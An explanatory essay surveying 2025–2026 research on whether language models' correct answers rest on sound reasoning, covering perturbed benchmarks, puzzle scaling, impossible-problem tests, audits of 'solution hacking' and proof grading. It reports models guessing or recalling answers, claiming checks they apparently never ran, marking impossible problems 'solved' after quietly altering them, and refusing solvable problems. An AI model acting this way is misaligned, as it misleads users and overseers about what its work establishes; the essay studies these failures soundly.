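Researchers who test language models usually have to guess in advance which wrong method a model might use. An obvious possibility is that it remembers the answers. GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, has been public for years, so a model may have seen its questions in training. Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues therefore built GSM-Symbolic, for which they turned 100 of the questions into templates and filled in new names and numbers to make 50 variants of each. A sound method still works with the new numbers, but remembered answers no longer fit. The 25 models they tested tended to do worse on the variants, which the researchers took as a sign of limits in the models' logical reasoning.

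Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of those models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. A model that finds a question hard will tend to fail on many of its fifty variants, so the variants are not independent evidence. Allowing for this makes the size of the drop much more uncertain. They also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals. After they accounted for that, the change was no longer significant in half of the remaining cases.

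Larger numbers can cause arithmetic errors even when the reasoning is sound. Suppose a model always sets up the right calculation but gets the arithmetic wrong on 5 per cent of the original questions and 10 per cent of the variants. Its score falls from 95 to 90 although it never used a wrong method. A model that slips on 5 per cent of both sets and has memorized about one answer in twenty without being able to work it out could show the same drop, so the scores alone aren't enough to distinguish the two. In three of the eight models with significant drops, the drop persisted under at least one of four other ways of asking for the answer, so the original prompt doesn't explain every drop. Długosz and colleagues tested only openly available models, most of them small by today's standards.

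Mirzadeh's team also added clauses that sound relevant but don't affect the answer. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, cites a fall in accuracy of up to 65 per cent from one such clause. A model that uses every number in a question will fail on these questions, though it may do well on others. But the added clause also makes the question longer, which could itself lower accuracy. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) tests this by adding filler text without a number that the model might wrongly use. Filler lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points, so length alone has little effect at this scale.

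Comparing questions of equal length and structure is a better solution when it is possible. Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, wrote sentences such as "The cat that the dog chased meowed" and gave each a counterpart with the same grammar and an unlikely meaning, in which a mailman seats a waiter. A reader who follows the grammar can answer questions about either. One who relies on what dogs and cats usually do will struggle with the waiter. With one or two nested clauses, three models of 2025 did about equally well on both kinds. With six, their average accuracy was more than 9 points higher on the plausible sentences. Accuracy fell on both kinds as the nesting deepened, which could happen to anyone, but the widening gap between them is harder to explain without the shortcut. (On questions about the consequences of an action, plausibility made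 the models do worse, so a single shortcut does not explain everything.)

Stronger models lose less accuracy when the text of a problem changes. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) took problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and altered the text in 13 ways, such as reversing the order of the words or writing the question in a zigzag. Where decoding was needed, they told the models how to undo the change. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by an average of 3 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8 per cent, while some openly available models lost around half. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52 per cent, but Golikov and colleagues attribute this to its refusals to answer many of the scrambled prompts, which don't show how it solves the problems it accepts. Its safety filters may have misclassified those prompts as attacks.

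Failures on the scrambled questions are also ambiguous, because a model has to unscramble the text before it can do the mathematics. Gemini scored 99 per cent on the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth in rows, but 65 per cent on the same problems when it ran up and down in columns.

GPT-5.4's small drop is good evidence that it does not depend on the usual layout of a question. It is weak evidence against memorization, because the problems were public and their answers had not changed, so a model could unscramble a familiar problem and recall the solution. *GSM-SEM* (2026), a newer framework that rewrites GSM8K and GSM-Symbolic questions, also keeps the final answer fixed. This avoids the need for a new answer key, but a model that recognizes the original question can still recall its answer. An unchanged score rules out only the wrong methods that would have failed on the changed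 questions.

### Longer puzzles

A tester can make a puzzle bigger instead of changing its wording. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The same short procedure works for any number of disks. A model that has learned the procedure should be able to solve larger puzzles, while one that has only seen small examples should get stuck.

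Apple researchers used puzzles of this kind in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) and reported that models trained to write out their reasoning suffered a "complete accuracy collapse" once the puzzles became large enough. Critics pointed out that a full list of moves could exceed the amount of text a model could produce, and that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so a model scored zero on those whatever it answered.

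Another difficulty is that accuracy can collapse on larger puzzles even when the solver's method is sound, because the number of moves grows very quickly. The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten. Suppose a solver knows the procedure perfectly but makes a random slip once in a thousand moves. If one slip spoils the answer, the solver succeeds 97 per cent of the time with five disks, 36 per cent with ten and 2 per cent with twelve.

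*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tests this explanation. Models had to give the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle, with the disks' labels shuffled so that a memorized solution would not help. Accuracy again collapsed as the required number of moves rose, and the curve fitted a mathematical model in which small random errors accumulate. The paper presents this as evidence against a failure of reasoning. The fit makes random errors a plausible explanation, but a different process could produce a similar curve. Checking where the first wrong move occurs, and whether a model repeats the mistake when it tries again, would help tell these explanations apart.

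In 2026, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results were "wrong", that they came from a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. He offered no data, though he said it would be interesting to revisit the results. His claim is believable given how much models have improved since 2025, but he works for the company that makes them. Running the puzzles again without the unsolvable ones would settle the question.

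If newer models do succeed, researchers will still disagree about why. Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies AI planning at Arizona State University, thinks models mostly don't learn the procedure, and that training on more examples extends the range of problems on which they can imitate its steps. If he is right, the newer models would also fail once a puzzle was large enough. Tal Linzen of New York University and Google, whose laboratory published results similar to Apple's, wants a system that applies a procedure reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning. For his purposes a slip on move 700 is a failure, even if it is weak evidence about whether the model knows what to do.

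### Questions with no right answer

Pfungst took away something that a sound method does not need, but a tester can also take away something it does. If the tester deletes the price from a shopping problem, no sound argument leads to the total. A model that gives a total anyway has guessed or assumed the price, or has remembered the original problem.

Golsefid tested four older or smaller models, including OpenAI's o4-mini, on altered versions of the 100 questions behind GSM-Symbolic. When a question left out essential information, the models reliably pointed this out. They did much worse when it contained an impossible premise, such as a class of 10 in which 12 pupils wear glasses. They often failed to check whether the numbers could all be true, and tended to calculate an answer without objecting.

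The newest models face a harder version of this test in engineering. *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested 14 models on 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair had a solvable version and a version made impossible by changing one given value or assumption. In one pair, a loaded beam rests on a bed that can push up but cannot pull down, and the beam's left end lifts by 3.49 mm. The solvable version includes a gauge reading that agrees with this, while the gauge in the impossible version shows the same end 2.84 mm lower than it started. Models had to finish by reporting "solved" or "cannot solve", and the prompt did not warn them that a problem might be flawed.

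Models that solved more problems were not always better at rejecting impossible ones. GPT-5.5 solved 16 of 25 separate problems of the same kinds and rejected 28 of the 30 impossible versions, while Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 and rejected only 7. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 rejected all 30. The solvable versions guard against crediting a model that rejects problems indiscriminately. An open model, gpt-oss-120b, rejected 10 impossible problems but also 14 solvable ones, and each time its only stated reason was that the calculation was too hard to do by hand.

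Three recent Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, failed to reject the impossible twin in 12 of 90 replies, although all 12 stated the flaw. In 11 of them, the model then solved a corrected problem, for instance by ignoring the gauge, and reported the original as "solved". An engineer who read the whole reply would find the warning, but software that read only the status would miss it. (AI raters classified the replies, with numerical checks on the answers.) Sonnet 5, an older model, made a more worrying mistake on the beam by taking the gauge reading as confirmation that the end of the beam had stayed down.

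In a follow-up paper, *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) found that the stated value alone was enough to identify the impossible problems in the earlier set almost perfectly. A model could in principle have rejected them because a number looked too large, without doing any mechanics.

For the follow-up, the researchers calculated the load at which a beam collapses and the speed at which a spinning disk bursts, then set problems at known distances above and below those limits, so that the stated value alone no longer showed whether a design was possible. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, a newer model not in the first study, both rejected all 70 impossible designs, including some only 0.01 per cent over the limit, and accepted all the possible ones. This is strong evidence that Opus 5.5's success on the earlier set did not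 depend on suspicious-looking numbers.

Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each rejected at most 2 of 20 impossible beams, and some of those they accepted were 10 to 30 per cent past collapse. Yet when Yang and Wang asked for the limit separately, the models' typical error was no more than 0.014 per cent. The questions may partly explain why the models rejected so few beams. Three of the four quantities requested for each beam still had valid values beyond collapse, but the model had to give one status for all four. The problems also did not specify which of two beam sections to use at a support, and most of the beams would have held with the stronger one. When Yang and Wang specified the weaker section, Opus 5 still rejected only 4 of 20.

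In a further test on new designs, Opus 5 (beams and disks) and Gemini (beams only) had to say only whether the load or speed was possible. Both rejected every impossible design, including those they accepted when asked for a full answer, and neither rejected a valid one, so they could evidently make the judgement. In the main experiment, the three models accepted 74 impossible designs and gave answers for them. In 27 of those replies, the model stated the violation or printed a limit below the given value. In another 29, the answer fitted an altered, solvable version of the problem. Only the remaining 18 showed no sign that the model had checked the limit.

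## How often AI models' right answers come with flawed solutions

Yang and Wang read the models' replies and found out how the models had come to accept impossible designs. Researchers can also read solutions to ordinary questions, including those a benchmark has marked right, and count how many are flawed. Audits from 2025 and 2026 found flawed solutions behind under 1 per cent to 69 per cent of right answers. The auditors defined flaws differently and read solutions from very different models.

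### Shortcuts at the essential step

For *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, researchers at Alibaba collected 3,528 solutions by eleven models to hard questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, from HLE and from competition-level sets. They looked for *solution hacking*, their term for reaching an answer that matches the key by using a shortcut in place of an essential step the question was supposed to test. An unexpected method counts as hacking only if it also fails to establish the answer, for instance by showing just that the answer fits some of the conditions.

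The researchers list five common shortcuts. A model may narrow in on a number by trial and error, try candidates until one fits, extend a pattern from a few cases, pick a plausible formula and fit its constants, or guess the answer and check it against some of the data. A catch-all category covers everything else, such as dropping an awkward condition and solving the easier problem.

In one physics question, a model had to find the shape of a hanging elastic rope whose natural length is zero. It got stuck on the forces, wrote that it had seen the answer before, then gave the correct answer, a parabola, and added a two-line justification. In a chemistry question, a model had to identify a thallium salt. It recalled thallium sulphate and confirmed that thallium makes up 81 per cent of its mass, but never worked out the figure for the carbonate (87 per cent) or the nitrate (77 per cent).

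A panel of AI models judged all the solutions without seeing the answer key. It found a shortcut in 8.2 per cent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's right answers and 44.1 per cent of those by GPT-4.1, an April 2025 model included as a weak reference. The other nine models fell between 11 and 29 per cent, with GPT-5.5 at 21 and Claude Opus 4.8 at 24.

These percentages depend on both how often a model reasons soundly and how often its shortcuts succeed. If we count a solution as sound when its answer was right and the panel found no shortcut, Gemini was right 44.0 per cent of the time and sound 40.4 per cent of the time, so about 6 per cent of its unsound solutions ended in the right answer. GPT-4.1 was right 10.1 per cent of the time and sound 5.7 per cent of the time, so about 5 per cent of its unsound solutions did. A right answer from GPT-4.1 is therefore slightly stronger evidence of soundness than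 one from Gemini, with a likelihood ratio of 21 against 17. But only 56 per cent of GPT-4.1's right answers came from sound solutions, compared with 92 per cent of Gemini's, because GPT-4.1 so seldom solves these questions soundly.

Shortcuts were much more common on harder questions. The panel flagged them in 2.2 per cent of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3 per cent of solutions to competition problems and 37.4 per cent of solutions to HLE questions. These figures include solutions with wrong answers, so they are not rates for right answers. The harder sets also include solutions from weaker models. With only the strongest model from each family, the rates still rise steeply, from 2.2 to 16.1 to 26.3 per cent.

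The form of the answer may matter too. PHYBench, a set of physics problems, is among the hardest in the audit but had the lowest rate of flawed solutions among the harder sets, at 16 per cent, against 42 per cent for HLE mathematics. The researchers suggest that a whole number or the name of a compound is easier to guess and check than a formula, though they present this as a pattern, not a proven cause.

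### A search that proves its answer

The main example of a shortcut in *Right Answer, Wrong Method* comes from a problem that gives a 32-digit number and asks which six consecutive primes multiply to it. The model took the sixth root, which is about 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplied runs of primes until one gave the right product. The researchers call this a hack because the model searched for the answer instead of deriving it from number theory and, in their view, verified only that the primes it found multiply to the given number.

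But matching the product is enough to prove the answer, because every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way, apart from their order. Suppose three consecutive primes multiply to 1,001. The cube root of 1,001 is just over 10, so we try primes around 10 and find that 7 × 11 × 13 = 1,001. No other primes have that product. The model's argument is likewise sound if its six numbers are consecutive primes and its multiplication is correct.

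The model may still have avoided the skill that the question was supposed to test. An examiner assessing that skill has reason to mark the solution down, or to write a question that a search can't solve, but someone checking whether the answer is established has no reason to do either.

The thallium solution doesn't establish its answer, because the model compared only one salt with the data. If it had also calculated the figures for the carbonate and the nitrate, it would have had grounds for rejecting them. Starting with a guess is harmless if the check that follows can exclude the alternatives.

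Recalled formulas are harder to classify. The researchers allow models to cite a well-known theorem, since it is a legitimate premise. But a model that recalls the result it was supposed to derive, as with the elastic rope, has assumed its conclusion. Cases in between depend on what a reader may take for granted, and a first-year student and a professor will disagree about that.

Most of the flagged solutions do not resemble the prime search. Numerical searches and runs through candidates account for 16 per cent of the shortcuts in mathematics, 6 per cent in chemistry and 2 per cent in physics. Guessed formulas make up 66 per cent of the shortcuts in physics, and guessed answers make up 60 per cent in chemistry. These shares are rough, because an early version of the AI auditor agreed with experts on the type of shortcut less than half the time. Some of the searches will be sound and some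 of the guesses will have adequate checks, so if the panel's verdicts are otherwise correct, fewer right answers have unsound solutions than have shortcuts.

### What the judges missed

To check those verdicts, the Alibaba researchers gave 300 solutions to 21 specialists with PhDs in the relevant subjects. Each solution went to one specialist, who labelled it without knowing an AI auditor's verdict. The specialists found shortcuts in 35.2 per cent of the solutions, but this does not estimate the rate among ordinary solutions, because the researchers had deliberately included many that an early auditor had flagged.

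The final panel consisted of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2. Its majority vote matched the specialists' judgement on 75.4 per cent of solutions. It found 61.2 per cent of the shortcuts the specialists had confirmed, but only 44 per cent of those in chemistry. It also flagged 17 per cent of the solutions the specialists had cleared.

Some of the missed shortcuts looked like careful work. In one solution, a model claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime. The early auditor believed the claim, but the specialist did the arithmetic and found that the number equals 23² × 1,867. The argument in the prime search is likewise sound only if the model actually ran the tests it reports.

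The panel's rates are lower bounds only if more than about 30 per cent of solutions contain shortcuts. The researchers treat them as lower bounds because the panel missed more shortcuts than it wrongly reported, but when shortcuts are rare, false reports can outnumber misses. If 10 solutions in 100 contain one, a panel with these error rates will find 6 of them and wrongly flag 15 of the other 90, so it will report 21 per cent.

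The error rates clearly vary. The panel flagged only 2.2 per cent of solutions to easy problems, so it cannot have been wrongly flagging 17 per cent there. When the researchers used the specialists' labels to correct the early auditor's counts for three strong models, the estimates rose in every subject. In physics, they rose from about 13 to about 22 per cent of all solutions. This supports the researchers' view for those three models taken together, but the figures for single models are less reliable. No model judged its own work, so a solution by Gemini, Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.2 counted as hacking only if both remaining judges agreed, and some of Gemini's apparent advantage may come from that rule.

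### Forbidding shortcuts

A model that takes a shortcut may be unable to derive the answer properly, or it may be able to but not do so. The Alibaba researchers tried to distinguish these cases by telling the three panel models to avoid shortcuts and to say when they could not solve a problem rigorously.

The strictest version of the instruction made the models name their method before starting and then label each key step as derived or guessed. On hard questions, the share of flagged solutions fell from 22.3 to 6.9 per cent, and the models declined to answer 22.5 per cent of the time. Right answers fell from 41.5 to 33.3 per cent, but right answers without a shortcut fell only from 34.7 to 31.3 per cent, so answers that had relied on shortcuts accounted for 4.8 of the 8.2 percentage points lost. A milder version, which still allowed the models to check every candidate where that was the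 proper method, reduced flagged solutions to 12.6 per cent without reducing the share of right answers that looked sound.

The researchers argue that if the models could have derived the answers they reached by shortcut, forbidding shortcuts should have produced more proper derivations. It did not do so on the hard questions as a whole. But on competition mathematics, one version of the instruction raised the rate of right answers without shortcuts from 51.9 to 56.2 per cent, so the models could evidently derive some answers they would otherwise have guessed or searched for. A shortcut therefore makes a particular solution defective but is weaker evidence about what the model can do.

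Strict instructions can also prevent sound solutions. In physics, where few right answers had relied on shortcuts, the strictest instructions reduced right answers without shortcuts from 26.7 to 20.9 per cent. The models therefore refused to answer some problems they could solve.

### What a right answer was worth in physics

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, physicists at Durham University and their colleagues looked for false statements instead of shortcuts. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered 79 physics questions from HLE in numbered steps. Physicists marked 174 of the 237 solutions. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 marked all 237 and reconsidered its verdicts after criticism from GPT-5.5. The lead author combined the two sets of labels and settled disagreements without seeing which labels came from the physicists and which from Opus 4.8.

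Of the 237 solutions, 130 had a right answer and no error, 24 had a right answer and an error, and 83 had a wrong answer. A solution picked at random from the whole set has a 55 per cent chance (130/237) of being free of error. Among the 154 solutions with right answers, the chance is 84 per cent (130/154). All 83 solutions with wrong answers contained errors, which brings the number of faulty solutions to 107. The share of these that reached the right answer, g, is therefore 24/107, or 0.22, and the likelihood ratio is 107/24, or about 4.5.

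That figure is surprisingly low for questions that all require exact answers. A right answer was about as strong a sign of sound reasoning as a right answer on a four-option question that pupils either understand or guess.

This is mostly due to the marking rule. The annotators looked for the first false statement in a solution, even if the model later corrected it or never used it. The researchers then examined how each of the 24 errors affected the solution. Eight were in an abandoned line of thought or were repaired before the conclusion, seven were in side remarks that the answer did not need, and another seven were calculation mistakes that did not change the result. In one of these calculations, the same wrong factor entered both halves and squared to one, so the errors cancelled, much as Drude's did, and the model got the right answer.

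Only two of the 24 solutions gave no valid argument for their answer. Part of one question was whether a particular resonance of a violin moves up or down when the player puts a mute on the bridge. The model answered "down" because the amplitude decreases, but the question was about the frequency, which also falls because the mute adds mass. The other question was how many of a set of values lie below 14. The model wrongly treated the values as identical pairs. The two values in one supposed pair are about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was right.

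Under the definition of a sound argument, a corrected slip or a false side remark does no harm, because the remaining steps still establish the answer. A mistake inside the calculation does make the argument unsound, even if the result survives it. Counting this way, nine of the right answers came from unsound arguments. The value of a right answer changes a great deal with the choice:

| What makes a solution unsound | Right answers affected | Soundness before the answer | Soundness after a right answer | g | Likelihood ratio |
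|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any false statement | 24 | 55% | 84% | 0.22 | 4.5 |
| A false step in the argument for the answer | 9 | 61% | 94% | 0.10 | 10 |
| No valid argument for the answer | 2 | 64% | 99% | 0.02 | 43 |

These ratios are imprecise because they rest on at most 24 solutions, and the three solutions to each question are not independent. When the physicists and the AI models had both marked a solution, they agreed 79 per cent of the time on whether it contained an error, and the lead author had to set the label for 16 of the 24. The people who settled the labels also knew the correct answers, which may have made errors easier to miss in solutions with right answers. Still, when these three models answered hard physics questions with corrected answer keys, they seem to have rarely reached right answers without any real argument.

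### Why other audits find more flaws, or fewer

The Durham and Alibaba audits can each pass a solution that the other would fail. Recalling a parabola from memory is a shortcut in the Alibaba audit but not an error under the Durham rule, because it involves no false statement and the rule excuses missing justification. A slip that the model corrects two lines later is an error under the Durham rule but not a shortcut. The Alibaba researchers ran an ordinary step-by-step error checker on right solutions. It flagged local slips in 53 per cent of the 117 solutions without shortcuts and passed 15 per cent of the 109 with them.

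The narrowest test is whether the written steps lead to the stated answer. *Beg to Differ* (Ovalle, Ross and colleagues, 2025) removed the final answer from more than 65,000 solutions to multiple-choice questions, mostly on history and politics, and had a language model choose the option that the remaining text supported. The choice differed from the original answer, or the text was inconclusive, in 0.9 to 13.3 per cent of cases, depending on the solving model and the language. The paper's separate figures for wrong answers imply a range of about 0.6 to 9 per cent for right ones, lowest in English and highest in Korean. A solution built on invented facts passes this test if the facts point to the right option. The judging model was also weak, since it agreed with the human readers in only 15 of the 24 cases used to check it.

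An auditor who counts every flaw will find more of them in long solutions. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) used one open model, Nemotron 3 Super, to generate 64 solutions to each of the 30 problems in the 2026 AIME competition. A jury of four other models read all 1,920 solutions and found defects in 505 of the 1,536 that had right answers, or 33 per cent. The solutions averaged about 154 steps. If the jury wrongly flagged one in 400 sound steps, with each error independent of the others, it would report a defect in about a third of flawless solutions of that length.

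Nobody checked the jury's verdicts on these solutions by hand, but they are informative. The jury flagged 372 of the 384 solutions with wrong answers. It found an average of 2.31 fatal defects in solutions with wrong answers and 0.17 in those with right answers, so at most about 17 per cent of the latter can have had a fatal defect, which is half the headline rate. On a second attempt, the model solved 76 per cent of the flagged problems when it received the jury's descriptions of the defects and 71 per cent when it received only their locations, so at least some of the descriptions were useful.

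The highest rates come from small models. Advani (2026), in *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, studied Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B, which have seven or eight billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Averaged over tasks in arithmetic, general knowledge and school science, between 50 and 69 per cent of their right answers came with flawed reasoning. The paper gives the example of a solution that calculates 15 per cent of 80 as 80 × 0.2 = 12. The multiplier should be 0.15, and 80 × 0.2 is 16, but the two errors cancel to give the right answer.

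Three AI judges gave each step a score of 1, 0.5 or 0, and a solution counted as flawed if its average was below 0.8. A four-step solution with one completely wrong step and no other errors therefore counts as flawed (average 0.75), but a six-step one does not (0.83). This makes the rate hard to compare with the others. The judges' agreement with each other also does not show that people would have agreed with them. Of the three models tested, the most capable had the highest rate. Advani suggests that its longer solutions gave it more opportunities for error, though extra steps alone should not lower an average.

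Among the eleven models in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, stronger models generally took fewer shortcuts, as did newer models within a family. The share of flagged solutions fell from 49.5 per cent for GPT-5.1 to 37.0 per cent for GPT-5.4. It also fell from 50.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 20.4 per cent for Opus 4.7, but then rose to 35.2 per cent for Opus 4.8. These figures include wrong answers, and one outside judge marked each family. The audit did not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, the models that rejected every impossible problem in Yang and Wang's first study, so its rates may not apply to them.

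The measured rate of shortcuts can depend as much on which model judges the solutions as on which model wrote them. When three models separately audited the same 300 solutions, Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged shortcuts in 26.4 per cent, Claude Opus 4.7 in 25.8 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 46.4 per cent.

### Percentages of different things

Among the 437 human-labelled solutions in *GRACE*, a benchmark of reasoning over supplied documents, 49.5 per cent of those with at least one unsupported step still ended in the right answer. This figure is g, the chance of a right answer when the reasoning is flawed. It is easy to mistake for the chance of flawed reasoning when the answer is right, which the audits above mostly give.

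With g at 0.495, a right answer can at most roughly double the odds that every step is supported. If half of all solutions are fully supported and those always reach the right answer, a right answer raises the probability of full support from 50 to 67 per cent, so a third of right answers have an unsupported step. If 90 per cent of solutions are fully supported, about one right answer in nineteen has an unsupported step.

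The rate in *GRACE* is high partly because it uses solutions on which three AI judges had disagreed, chosen to make the test difficult for graders. *GRACE* also counts a step as unsupported if it uses knowledge from outside the document, even if that knowledge is true. This is reasonable for a system that has to stick to a contract or a patient's notes, but it means that a flagged step may contain nothing false.

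The second result comes from ConceptARC, a set of puzzles described in *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023). The solver sees pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In *Right Answers, Wrong Reasons* (2026), one model attempted 160 of these puzzles three times each, and a second model judged the reasoning. In 38 per cent of the 480 attempts, the answer and the reasoning did not match. But this figure combines right answers from flawed reasoning with wrong answers from sound reasoning, such as when a model understands the rule but colours a square wrongly. The figure alone therefore does not show that any right answers came from flawed reasoning.

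Researchers at the Santa Fe Institute took more care over the judging in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025). They asked OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 for the rule as well as the grid, and people sorted the rules into three classes. They applied the same criteria to rules that human participants had written in an earlier study. The models' rules almost always matched their grids, whether the grids were right or wrong, so the rules are a fair guide to what a model was doing.

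A puzzle of this kind can have more than one rule that works. Suppose that in every example the largest shape is red, and it stays while the others disappear. "Keep the largest shape" and "keep the red shape" both fit. If the largest shape in the new grid is also red, both rules give the right answer. The second rule contains no mistake that a reader could point to, even though it isn't the one the puzzle's author had in mind. As with the six primes, an auditor has to decide whether an unintended method is a flaw, and the examples alone give no reason to prefer either rule.

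### When the answer key is wrong

All these audits depend on knowing which answers are right. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* closely reviewed 99 physics questions from HLE and judged that 16 had reference answers that were wrong or made no physical sense. The researchers reported these to the organizers and used corrected answers for the 14 that remained in their study. The specialists who labelled solutions for *Right Answer, Wrong Method* found faults, including wrong reference answers and problems with no correct answer, in about 3 per cent of their sample.

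Some answer keys are merely too narrow. One HLE question about metal fatigue requires assuming a maximum number of load cycles. The reference answer assumes ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice, so a model that assumes one million is marked wrong even if its reasoning is sound. The Durham researchers removed questions like this one.

Hard benchmarks are especially likely to contain wrong answer keys if their makers keep only questions that current models fail. A model that correctly solves a question with a wrong key is marked wrong, so the question looks hard and stays in the benchmark. As models improve and solve more of the questions with correct keys, a growing share of their remaining "mistakes" will be on questions where the key is wrong.

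Faulty answer keys weaken a wrong mark as evidence about the reasoning more than they weaken a right mark. Suppose that 16 per cent of the keys are wrong, as in the Durham review, and that no answer matches a wrong key. Sound and unsound solutions then both lose 16 per cent of the right marks they would otherwise receive, so the likelihood ratio for a right mark stays at 4.5. But a sound solution has a 16 per cent chance of being marked wrong. With the Durham figures for soundness and g, about one in five solutions marked wrong would contain no error.

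## Proofs, programs and research papers judged as whole work

A question that begins "prove that" states the conclusion, so everyone who hands in a proof has the right one. This means that g, the chance that unsound reasoning ends in a right answer, is 1, and examiners learn nothing until they read the proof. Programs and research papers need a reader too, although quicker checks, such as automated tests, are often available. When an expert reads work that has already been through a quicker check, we can see how much the check misses.

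### Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries sharing a border have different colours. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof in the *American Journal of Mathematics*. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a mistake.

Kempe supposed that some maps need five colours and took one with as few countries as possible. He showed that every map has a country with at most five neighbours. Removing that country leaves a smaller map, so four colours are enough for the rest. Kempe then tried to show that one of the four colours can always be freed for the missing country, which would mean that the map never needed a fifth.

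With three neighbours or fewer, a colour is already free. Suppose there are four, coloured red, green, blue and yellow in order around the gap. The red neighbour belongs to a chain made up of every country that can be reached from it by crossing only red and blue countries. If this chain does not include the blue neighbour, swapping red and blue all along it turns the red neighbour blue and frees red. If the chain does include the blue neighbour, it separates the green neighbour from the yellow one. The chain of green and yellow countries that starts at the green neighbour then can't reach the yellow one, so swapping those two colours along it frees green.

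The argument is sound up to this point. With five neighbours, one colour can appear twice, and Kempe made two swaps, one for each country of the repeated colour. Either swap alone keeps the colouring valid, but Heawood drew a map on which making both gives two adjacent countries the same colour.

Heawood's map can itself be coloured with four colours, so it refuted Kempe's argument but not the theorem. Nobody could have found the mistake by looking for a map that needs five colours, because the theorem is true. Much of the proof also remained useful. Heawood used Kempe's chains to prove that five colours are always enough, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used them in their computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem in 1976. A marker who had to pass or fail Kempe's 1879 paper would have been right to fail it, but the mark would not have shown how much of the paper was good.

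### Answer marks and proof marks

Among mathematics competitions for school pupils, the American AIME marks only the final number, while the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) and the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) mark written proofs. Both olympiads set six problems, and graders score each from 0 to 7 points.

In early 2025, language models did well on AIME and very badly on proofs. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) evaluated 11 models on that year's USAMO, and the best model released before the contest scored just under 5 per cent. For *Brains vs. Bytes*, Mahdavi, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) had people grade olympiad proofs and concluded that the models' occasional right answers often came from pattern recognition or shortcuts. Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) built IneqMath, a benchmark of olympiad-level inequalities, and used automated judges to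 mark each solution's answer and steps. When the steps also had to be right, OpenAI's o1 scored below 10 per cent, and some models' scores fell by as much as 65.5 percentage points.

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 400 olympiad problems with short answers and 60 that required proofs, which experts graded. OpenAI's o3 and the open model DeepSeek R1 scored almost the same on short answers, at 61.1 and 60.8 per cent. On the 30 easier proof problems, o3 scored 54.8 per cent and R1 scored 29.0. On the 30 harder ones, o3 scored 20.5 per cent and R1 scored 3.8.

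The two sets contain different problems, and the proof problems were harder, so o3's fall from 61 to 20 per cent does not mean that two thirds of its right answers had bad arguments behind them. But both models faced the same problems, so difficulty alone doesn't explain why their proof marks differed so much when their answer marks were equal. R1 may have guessed more of its answers, or it may have been worse at writing down arguments it had found. A grader can't tell which, because a proof earns marks only for what is written.

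By spring 2026, the gap had closed for the best models. MathArena, run by researchers at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, evaluates new models on recent competitions. The results below come from *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026).

| Model | Final-answer problems | USAMO 2026 proofs | False statements not "proved" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 95.2% | 37.7% |
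| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 74.4% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 76.1% | 60.7% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% | 4.5% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were only four points apart on final answers, but GPT-5.4 scored twice as high on proofs. Final-answer scores were therefore still a poor guide to a model's proofs, except among the very best models. The USAMO has only six problems, and the MathArena researchers warn against using so few to rank models. Some of the lost marks also have little to do with soundness. According to Enterprise DNA, a consultancy, Opus 4.6 hit the limit on how much text it could handle, and an unfinished proof earns few marks even if every line is correct.

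Three AI models graded these proofs, and people then reviewed every solution. The review affected some models' scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro, grading alone, would have given Opus 4.6 a score of 66.1 per cent instead of 47.0.

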